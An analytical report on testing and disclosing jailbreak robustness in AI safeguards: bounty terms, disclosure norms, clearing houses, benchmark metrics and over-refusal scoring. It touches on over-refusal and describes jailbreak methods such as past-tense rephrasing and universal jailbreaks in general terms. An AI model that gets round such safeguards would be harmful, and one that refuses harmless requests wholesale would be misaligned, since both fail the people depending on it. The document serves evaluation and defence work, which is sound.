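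The same position paper notes that researchers broke most of the early defences for image classifiers, often with standard attacks that already existed when the defences appeared. The defenders could have found these failures themselves, but other researchers had more reason to look, since breaking a published defence can be published as a new paper. These papers eventually correct the record, but a company may have adopted the defence by then.

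### What a passed test tells a reader

Suppose researchers publish 100 defences, of which 5 are robust. If all 100 pass a static test, a defence that passed still has a 5% chance of being robust.

Now suppose that an adaptive test passes every robust defence and 5% of the others. The 5 robust defences pass, along with an average of 4.75 of the remaining 95. A defence that passes then has a 5/9.75, or about 51%, chance of being robust. In general, if a share *r* of defences is robust, and the test passes a robust defence with probability *s* and any other with probability *f*, then

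$$P(\text{robust}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{rs}{rs+(1-r)f}$$

| Test | Robust defences that pass | Other defences that pass | Chance that a passing defence is robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, stops nothing | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Static, stops half of the weak defences | 5 | 47.5 | 9.5% |
| Adaptive, misses 20% of the weak defences | 5 | 19 | 21% |
| Adaptive, misses 5% | 5 | 4.75 | 51% |
| Adaptive, misses 1% | 5 | 0.95 | 84% |

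*Invented figures, calculated from the formula above with 5 robust defences in 100.*

Even a fairly good adaptive test leaves much doubt when robust defences are rare. The 5% is invented, but a low figure is plausible. Tramèr's team broke all 13 image defences it examined, and Nasr's team broke all 12 language model defences it examined. Neither team chose its targets at random, so their results don't show the true share of defences that are robust.

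Defence researchers who run the stronger, adaptive test do more work and risk losing their main result, while most of the benefit goes to readers. Suppose 100 teams each test a defence, and five of the defences are robust. If every team runs only the static test, all 100 can report success. If every team runs an adaptive test that misses 5% of the weak defences, about 10 can. A company that picks one of the passing defences at random would then get a robust one about half the time, instead of one time in twenty.

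A team whose defence is robust has the opposite interest, because an adaptive test would distinguish its defence from the other 99 and a static test would not. But the team gains only if reviewers and customers can tell a strong adaptive test from a weak one. A weak test passes nearly every defence, and it looks much the same as a strong one in a paper's abstract.

Nasr and colleagues ask developers of defences to release them in a simple form that people can easily query, so that outsiders can take on some of the work of finding failures. They also defend publishing their own attack methods, despite the risk of misuse, because without strong public tests people would deploy defences that only appear robust.

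### Reporting a jailbreak to its developer

A jailbreak report helps a developer fix a weakness, but also creates evidence that the weakness existed. In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the nonprofit MATS Research, and Gleave argued that the present arrangements for reporting jailbreaks mostly serve developers. They complained that few developers accept reports, and that those that do impose confidentiality agreements and grade the severity of the reports themselves. They also suspected that some developers prefer not to know about jailbreaks because they fear lawsuits.

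They found concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks at only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Programme | Who may report | Top reward | Publication by the person who reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Restricted by an agreement that covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
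| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Allowed once the timing is settled with Anthropic |

*From the companies' terms and, for the cyber programme, the description by Barton-Cooper and Gleave.*

The companies' documents support the complaint about secrecy. Participants in Anthropic's biology programme may say that it exists and that they take part in it, but they need permission to reveal the test questions, details of the classifiers or any jailbreak, even a resolved one. Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely. The terms of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty place all findings and communications under the company's confidentiality agreement.

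The complaint about grading is also valid. Anthropic awards bounties at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric. OpenAI publishes what a full success requires but decides partial awards at its discretion. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave recalled that one developer had answered a report of a severe universal jailbreak with "that's not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of output as a top-priority emergency. Gleave did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check his account as they can check published terms.

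The terms of both bounties cover only biology, although the essay describes them as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Someone with a jailbreak for chemical weapons would therefore have even fewer options than the essay implies. The essay also calls for programmes that run all year instead of for a month or two, but Anthropic's biology programme was already ongoing and OpenAI had made its own ongoing on July 9. Both still admit only people whose applications they accept.

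Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for security flaws. The pair tried Google's feedback buttons and its form for illegal content, but found no way to describe a jailbreak method and no promise that anyone would act. SpaceXAI directs jailbreak reports to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

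Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, examined 12 systems for reporting flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three accept anonymous reports. Nine allow public disclosure, but the developer-run systems among them are for ordinary security vulnerabilities. The team found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when one method might work on several companies' models. Many researchers did not know where to send a report.

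People who report jailbreaks also take legal risks. Looking for harmful outputs usually breaks a developer's usage policy, and the developer's promise not to sue security researchers may exclude jailbreaks. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, an earlier paper by some of the *FLARE-AI* researchers, lists the lack of legal protection among the main obstacles to outside testing.

The evidence that developers avoid reports out of fear of liability is weaker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company may hesitate to document its models' risks because the record could help someone prove negligence. They add that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, and retreated after a public backlash. This shows that liability matters to developers, but not that any of them ignored a report because of it. Ignoring a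 report might not help a developer in court, since an automated reply is evidence that the email arrived.

### Software flaws get different terms

Developers already accept open disclosure for ordinary software flaws. In the terms of its security bounty, Anthropic supports researchers' right to disclose vulnerabilities publicly. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, it asks anyone who finds a vulnerability that affects several AI services to report it to each company separately. It is unclear whether the biology bounty's agreement allows participants to report a jailbreak to other affected companies.

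Anthropic also finds flaws in other organisations' software. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published in November, cut the usual wait before Anthropic discloses these flaws from 90 days to 30 for serious ones and 45 for the rest, with exceptions for compelling security reasons. People who report jailbreaks under Anthropic's biology programme, however, have no date after which they may discuss them publicly.

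OpenAI now pays up to $172,000, bonuses included, for an exceptional flaw in its software (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is more than three times its top reward for a universal biology jailbreak. This doesn't show that OpenAI considers jailbreaks less important, because the size of a bounty also depends on how hard the flaw is to find and who else would pay for it.

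### Reasons for secrecy

Secrecy is well justified when publication would give anyone a working method for extracting weapons advice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. They would still let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They also want exceptions that let researchers inform governments and other affected developers.

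Disclosure deadlines from software security may not transfer directly to jailbreaks. A software patch usually closes a particular hole, but a new classifier may block one form of a jailbreak and miss its variants. This makes it harder to tell when a jailbreak has been fixed, and 30 days may be too short for jailbreaks involving biology. The method may also still work on another company's model, which is a reason both to delay publication and to tell that company at once. The current agreements delay publication but do not clearly allow researchers to warn the other company.

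Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool, since fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both sides are partly right, because developers can often block a known jailbreak within weeks, but nobody has a general fix and dissimilar attacks still work. Even if repairs are as slow as Google suggests, a company still benefits from knowing what is broken.

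Developers publish some damaging findings about their own safeguards. Researchers at Anthropic reported that its strongest models keep most of their ability when jailbroken, so the company can no longer argue in its safety cases that a jailbreak would make these models much less capable. Anthropic also disclosed details of the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension, though those details supported its claim that the bypass was minor. Readers can't tell from such publications what proportion of damaging findings is released, because the developer decides what to publish and when.

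### Who pays the tester

The critics have interests too. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tests unreleased models for developers including OpenAI, and released models for public bodies including the EU AI Office. More outside testing would probably bring it more work. But it may also lose clients by criticising developers publicly, so its complaints count for somewhat more than those of someone with nothing to lose. Barton-Cooper also has a personal grievance over the report that SpaceXAI ignored. These interests matter little for claims about published terms, but more for accounts of private disputes over severity.

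Dependence on developers also affects test results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders usually get confidential information under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing and scope, and whether its results are published. A reader of a favourable assessment may therefore be unable to tell whether someone softened or omitted unfavourable findings.

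The team proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. People who move between auditing and the industry would have to wait before starting the new job. The team also wants other ways to fund audits, because the audited company usually pays. Government testers don't rely on developers for fees, but they still need their cooperation to get early models and to have safeguards switched off one at a time.

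### Arrangements that serve both sides

Bounties for universal jailbreaks give researchers a reason to tell the developer instead of selling the method or posting it. They work less well for people who want public credit, such as academics whose careers depend on publications, because the findings must stay secret. Researchers who aren't admitted to a bounty programme can't get paid for reporting to the developer. Some third parties also buy jailbreaks. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme covering many companies' models, said during Fable 5's suspension that it already had 11 jailbreaks for the model, although it has a commercial interest in making such findings sound important.

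When companies publish attacks jointly, they share the embarrassment of having their defences broken. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked together on the study that broke the 12 defences, including Google's own Model Armor. If each company had published attacks only on its competitors' products, readers would have had reason to suspect the choice of targets. However, the study tested individual defences, not the complete safeguards around any company's flagship chatbot.

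Anthropic's cyber programme comes closest to the norms of software security. Anyone may report a flaw without signing a confidentiality agreement, and may also tell other affected companies. Anthropic published the draft severity scale with the programme, so outsiders can dispute a grade using the same scale as the company. The programme pays nothing, so it will appeal mainly to people who value credit or want the flaw fixed.

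Sharing among developers is harder to arrange. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement that lets its members exchange information about jailbreaks, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to ask its members to publish how much they use it. Gleave also described a workshop where someone proposed that developers notify each other before training models whose reasoning people can't read. Some participants resisted even that because they feared leaking trade secrets.

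### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Software security solved a similar problem with an intermediary. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has accepted reports of vulnerabilities, contacted the affected companies, and arranged a period of secrecy before publication, so no company can keep a finding secret indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar intermediary for jailbreaks. It would also grade severity by one standard, pay rewards from a fund that developers pay into, and publish how long each company takes to fix its models.

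Researchers had been working towards such a body for some time. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a standard flaw report form that includes a measure of how often the undesirable output appears, so that the recipient can tell a rare accident from a reliable method. The group also discussed piloting a "Disclosure Coordination Center", Myers reported for Stanford's AI institute.

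The most concrete result is FLARE-AI, a free tool for reporting AI flaws. Users fill in one form, with 6 required fields and up to 30 in all, and receive a report that both people and computers can read. The tool suggests which developers, security bodies and databases to send it to. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that informing a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. At its launch on July 1, the tool was still a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

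FLARE-AI's developers have connected it to CERT/CC, among other destinations. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's specialists will review these reports and, where warranted, coordinate disclosure among the affected companies. They can also assign the public identification numbers used for software vulnerabilities. People still have to verify each jailbreak and agree on a deadline, which takes longer than the paperwork FLARE-AI handles.

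A central collection of working jailbreaks would be a valuable target for thieves. Longpre and colleagues reduce this risk by not storing reports, but a clearing house that grades jailbreaks and tests fixes would have to store them. If developers funded the clearing house, it could come under the same pressure as an auditor they pay. Developers may also decline to take part. CERT/CC can publish a software flaw if a company refuses to respond, but publishing a method for extracting weapons instructions would be much harder to justify, so the threat of publication that makes software companies cooperate is weaker here.

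### Does government pressure encourage disclosure?

A developer's willingness to disclose depends on how much worse it fares if it stays silent. Let *D* be the cost of disclosing a jailbreak itself, in lost sales or restrictions. If it says nothing, an outsider reveals the jailbreak with probability *q*, at a cost to the developer of *H*. Considering only these costs, disclosure is in the developer's interest if

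$$D<qH$$

If a government suspends a model whenever it learns of a jailbreak, *D* is almost as large as *H*. The developer then usually loses less by staying silent, unless exposure is nearly certain. Punishing concealment much more severely than the jailbreak itself has the opposite effect. This comparison leaves out the value of fixing the flaw and any concern for the public, both of which favour disclosure.

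The suspension of Fable 5 fits either description, because some officials seem to have reacted to the bypass itself, while a person familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing it. Developers also have to guess what will alarm officials. The security expert Katie Moussouris told *The Atlantic* that Fable 5's behaviour was just "the model working as intended" for cyber defence (quoted in Willison, 2026). If a finding that an expert considers normal can get a product suspended, a cautious company may run fewer tests or put less in writing.

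So far, the visible response has been more openness, at least about cyber misuse, the subject that worried the government. Within weeks, Anthropic published its list of blocked cyber requests and its draft severity scale, and began accepting reports of cyber jailbreaks from anyone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the new reporting programme to outside pressure, and the timing supports this. In August, Anthropic still required confidentiality agreements for biology jailbreaks, which had caused no comparable dispute.

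## How should a robustness claim be tested and reported?

When researchers and developers each choose the attacker, budget and judge that suit them, readers can't compare the results. Several groups have proposed common rules. Some proposals list what a developer should document, while others supply a ready-made test, shared software or extra measurements.

### What a developer should document

In the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025), the UK institute recommends five steps to developers:

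1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and what the developer is assuming.
2. Describe the planned safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful help, some keep attackers from using the system at all, and some keep the other two kinds working over time.
3. Collect evidence, such as red teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks, and have outsiders produce or review some of it.
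4. Plan regular reassessments, because people will find new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, write down why, and show the reasoning to outside reviewers.

A developer who states the requirement first can't easily change it after a bad result. But the steps don't specify how much robustness is enough, so a developer could follow all five and still choose a weak attacker or a small budget. The AI Security Institute has since described this as a key remaining challenge. Developers and governments need to agree on what to measure and what threshold to set for a given level of risk.

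*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026), a report from the research organisation GovAI, covers only biology but is more specific about what to publish. Under the first two of its seven recommendations, companies would report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, and how often the safeguards block harmless prompts. Companies would also report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards.

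The third recommendation is to assess each major version of a service separately, because a company may offer one model with different safeguards to different customers. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share an underlying model, so a single score for that model would be misleading. Under the next two, companies would specify how safeguards must strengthen as a model becomes more useful for biological misuse, and how they respond to new findings. The last two would give vetted scientists access to less restricted models, under extra oversight.

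The GovAI report acknowledges that current tests mostly cover model-level safeguards and neglect access controls and monitoring. It sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine results for all three. Combining the results is difficult because safeguards often miss the same attacks, as Luo and Han found with filters.

### The Resilience Gap

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, offers a ready-made test instead of a reporting standard. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe a draft version. They send a system hazardous prompts, first unaltered and then with publicly known jailbreaks, and the same judge assesses both sets of responses. If *S* is the share of responses that the judge considers safe, then

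$$\text{Resilience Gap}=S_{\text{unaltered}}-S_{\text{jailbroken}}$$

A small gap doesn't mean that a system is safe, as four invented systems show.

| System | Safe responses, unaltered prompts | Safe responses, jailbroken prompts | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually refuses | 98% | 78% | 20 points |
| Often complies | 62% | 57% | 5 points |
| Always complies | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Refuses everything, harmless requests included | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

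The second system has a smaller gap than the first but gives nearly twice as many harmful responses under attack. Goel and colleagues report both safety grades along with the gap, so a careful reader would notice this. They also suggest that companies set a maximum gap for each type of hazard before release. Companies that do this also need a minimum baseline score, or they could approve a system that always complies with harmful requests.

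Using the same judge for both sets makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove the judge's errors. If its true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) are the same with and without jailbreaks, then

$$\text{observed gap}=(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\times\text{true gap}$$

If the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, a true gap of 25 points would appear as 20. But jailbreaks can distort responses and change the judge's error rates, so the measured gap could be too large or too small.

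MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that jailbreaks reduced the share of safe responses by an average of 19.81 percentage points across 39 text models. Of these models, 35 received a lower grade. The other four may also have scored lower, since each of the five grades covers a range of scores. For five systems that accept images as well as text, the average fall was 25.27 percentage points.

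These results are little help to someone choosing a model, because MLCommons tested only models with downloadable weights and did not name them. The text prompts were single messages in English, taken from a practice set that developers can use. MLCommons keeps a hidden set for the official grades in its ordinary safety benchmark. It planned to add public leaderboards, more languages and a more accurate judge in version 1.0 of the jailbreak test.

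MLCommons warns that the safety scores in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* are substantially uncertain because of the choice of prompts, the judge's errors and the variation between a system's responses to the same prompt. The grades are also relative to a group of reference models, so a good grade means that a system appears at least as safe as those models, which may themselves be easy to jailbreak.

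### Refusing everything

A system that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of 0% but be useless. Evaluators should therefore report a robustness score with an over-refusal rate measured on the same system with the same settings. Otherwise, a developer could make a filter strict for the robustness test and looser for the over-refusal test, and report two good scores that no single configuration achieves.

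The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis combines both rates in its Safety Index, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026) and launched on December 1 with 56 models. Four of the index's five components are versions of public tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, tests whether common jailbreak techniques overcome a model's refusals.

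Harmful and harmless requests in the index cover the same types of harm, so a model can't score well by refusing everything on a sensitive subject. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests refused, *R*, and the share of harmless requests answered, *C*, with more weight on *R*. How severely a score of this kind penalises over-refusal depends on the weight *w* and on the type of mean. Two common types are

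$$\text{arithmetic}=wR+(1-w)C\qquad\qquad \text{harmonic}=\frac{1}{\dfrac{w}{R}+\dfrac{1-w}{C}}$$

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 66.7 | 0 |
| Permissive | 50% | 98% | 66.0 | 59.8 |
| Selective | 90% | 95% | 91.7 | 91.6 |

*Invented models, with a weight of two-thirds on refusals.*

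The useless model scores slightly higher than the permissive one under the arithmetic mean but scores zero under the harmonic mean, where a high score on one rate can't make up for a zero on the other. Publishing *R* and *C* separately would let readers apply their own weights.

The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, and leaves out subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgment. This avoids many disputes about which requests are harmful, but it also means the index can't settle disputes over dual-use requests, like the one that led to Fable 5's suspension.

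Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services, but runs models with downloadable weights on its own machines without safety classifiers. Testing without classifiers is realistic for attackers who have the weights, but a company that runs such a model behind good filters may get much better results than those in the index.

### The case for simpler targets

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues argue that jailbreak tests combine two questions: whether a developer trained a model to refuse something, and whether the refusal survives an attack. HarmBench, for example, includes requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Some developers never trained their models to refuse these requests, so the models may comply without a jailbreak, and the overall score counts their compliance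 as a lack of robustness.

One proposal is to use targets that a program can check without a judge. For example, testers can try to make a model use explicit slurs, which are much easier to detect than harmful advice. They can also train a model to withhold a secret key unless the user enters a hidden trigger, and then see whether an attack can extract the key. Because the testers know that the trigger works, they know that a failed attack wasn't good enough. In an ordinary jailbreak test, a failed attack may mean that the model is robust or that the attack was weak.

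Schwinn and colleagues also want academics to work mainly on models with downloadable weights, so that others can reproduce the results. For research on hosted models, they suggest that companies keep fixed versions available for a guaranteed period.

One objection to simple targets is that they may miss the harms that matter, and the paper itself sets out the case for this objection. Real attackers face whole systems, with filters and account monitoring as well as a model. Some image classifiers that withstood small pixel changes failed when the colours or the weather in the picture changed. People, rather than automated attacks, discovered that putting a request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading language models of the time.

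Schwinn and colleagues reply that simple tests would complement broader ones, and that not every study needs to cover the whole problem. This is a good answer for research on attack algorithms. *Claudini*, for example, used a simple test of whether an attack could make Meta SecAlign output a chosen word. The reply is weaker for a company deciding whether to release a model, because extracting a key shows little about whether someone could get usable weapons advice.

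The paper predicted that researchers were unlikely to break large numbers of language model defences, as they had with image classifiers, because testing would be too expensive. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues broke 12. However, their team included people from three leading AI companies, so the cost may still deter smaller groups.

### Shared software and more measurements

Two teams can run the same attack on the same model and get different results because their software differs. *AdversariaLLM* provides tested versions of 12 attacks and 13 judges, along with sets of harmful requests and of harmless requests that look harmful. It also corrects errors in how earlier tools prepared text for a model. On some models, these corrections raised the measured attack success rate by up to 28% with the same weights, requests and attack algorithm.

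Researchers often process many prompts at once to save time, which can change a model's responses even when random sampling is turned off. With standard software, Llama 3.1 8B's response to a prompt in a batch matched its response to the same prompt sent alone only 19% of the time. The toolbox raises this to 71%. It also saves the exact input at every step, because some chat formats insert the current date. It warns users who depart from a judge's published settings.

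The toolbox is mainly for models with downloadable weights and assumes that the defence is part of the model, so it doesn't yet suit hosted systems that rely on separate classifiers, including several of the best-defended products.

Better software makes an attack success rate (ASR) easier to reproduce, but ASR is still only one measure of an attack. Xu and colleagues compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and found that 20 measured attacks by ASR alone. Their own framework, Security Cube, also measures an attack's consistency, its cost, and how well it works on other models. They tested 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025.

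| Attack | Average ASR | Lowest and highest ASR | Concentration | Tokens used per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 66.6% | 0% to 91% | 0.12 | 5,682 |
| ActorBreaker | 61.4% | 25% to 79.5% | 0.11 | 81,789 |
| LLM-Adaptive | 57.7% | 0% to 99% | 0.16 | 444,005 |
| CodeAttacker | 54.6% | 28% to 80% | 0.11 | 889 |

*From Xu and colleagues. They measured token use on Llama 3 8B only.*

LLM-Adaptive and CodeAttacker have similar average ASRs, but LLM-Adaptive succeeded more than 90% of the time on six models and at most 5% of the time on the other four. CodeAttacker worked to some extent on all ten and used about one five-hundredth as many tokens. The concentration column summarises how unevenly an attack's success is spread. If $\alpha_i$ is the ASR on model *i*, then

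$$\text{concentration}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\left(\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_{j}\alpha_j}\right)^2$$

With ten models, it is 0.1 if an attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if the attack works on only one.

The consistency measure is less useful. For each of 12 questions, the team generated ten attack prompts and calculated the standard deviation of the results. If a share *p* of the ten prompts succeed, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is zero whether the attack always works or never works. Readers also need the ASR to tell a reliable attack from a useless one.

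Security Cube measures a defence by how much it reduces the attack success rate, how much computation and time it adds, and how it affects ordinary tasks. The reduction can depend almost entirely on the attack. The filter LlamaGuard stopped over 99% of successful LLM-Adaptive attacks on two models, but only 25% of successful PAIR attacks on one of those models and none on the other. The ordinary tasks were in mathematics and logic, so they wouldn't show whether a filter blocks harmless chemistry questions.

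### Public benchmarks or expert attackers?

Fixed public benchmarks are easy to repeat, and every model faces the same requests and attacks, so anyone can compare them. But developers can train against these benchmarks, either on purpose or because the requests end up in the training data. Xu and colleagues saw much lower attack success rates on several newer models and wondered whether the developers had trained them on HarmBench. After two further experiments, they concluded that such training could not explain the whole improvement.

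Keeping the requests secret makes such training harder. The security company Gray Swan does this for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and gets new attacks from public red teaming competitions. But outsiders can't check whether secret requests are harmful or whether the judge was right. The requests also aren't fully secret when the developer hosts the model, because the tester has to send them to the developer's servers.

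Gray Swan reports the chance that a jailbreak works in a single attempt. For chemical weapons, that chance is 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the rate after ten could be anywhere from 5.7% to 44% for Gemini 4 Neon and from 1.4% to 13% for GPT-6.2 Astra, depending on how much the chance of success varies between requests. Also reporting the rates after ten and a hundred attempts would remove this uncertainty.

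Adaptive testing by experts can find weaknesses that fixed tests miss, as the differing results for GPT-5.5 suggest. But the result depends on who the experts are, how long they work and what the developer shows them, so a second team might need twice as long or find nothing.

A developer needs both fixed benchmarks and adaptive tests. A fixed benchmark is good for detecting weak safeguards, as in FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, and for noticing when an update has made a model worse. A claim that safeguards stop determined attackers should rest on adaptive testing. Developers can make adaptive tests easier to repeat by publishing the testers' experience, hours, access and knowledge of the system, and by keeping the tested version available to a second team.

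### From "ASR is 2%" to a complete claim

Suppose a developer announces that a model's "ASR is 2%". The figure comes from a test in which a judge model scored an automated attack as successful on 10 of 500 prohibited requests.

The developer first has to check the judge. Specialists label a separate sample of results from the same attack, including the step that picks the best of many responses. They find that the judge recognises 80% of real successes and wrongly passes 0.5% of failures. The corrected ASR is

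$$\frac{0.02-0.005}{0.80-0.005}\approx 1.9\%$$

If the 500 requests are a random sample of similar requests, 10 successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0% to 3.7% for the uncorrected rate. Applying the same correction to both ends gives 0.6% to 4.0%. This range assumes that the judge's error rates are known exactly. If the judge marked 1% of failures as successes, rather than 0.5%, the corrected estimate would be 1.3%.

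With the other missing details added, the claim could read:

> In November 2026, testers attacked version 3.1 of our assistant with its input and output filters on and account bans off. The attacker saw only the text of each response but knew how the filters worked, and used a program that adapted its attacks to the filters. The attacker could send up to 100 queries for each of 500 prohibited chemistry and cybersecurity requests, at an average cost of $4 per request. An attack succeeded if any response contained at least half the details in a rubric written by specialists. The attack success rate was 1.9% (95% confidence interval 0.6% to 4.0%), after correction for a judge that missed 20% of successes and counted 0.5% of failures as successes. Before correction, it was 0.2% after one query, 0.8% after ten and 2.0% after a hundred. Unaltered requests, sent 100 times each, succeeded in 0.2%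 of cases. Six specialists with the same access spent 200 hours looking for a single method that worked on 75% of the requests and did not find one. With the same settings, the assistant refused or blocked 12 of 1,000 harmless requests on the same subjects (1.2%, interval 0.6% to 2.1%). Without the filters, it refused 3.

A headline could shorten this to "1.9% ASR for an adaptive, text-only attacker with 100 queries per request; 1.2% of harmless requests refused".
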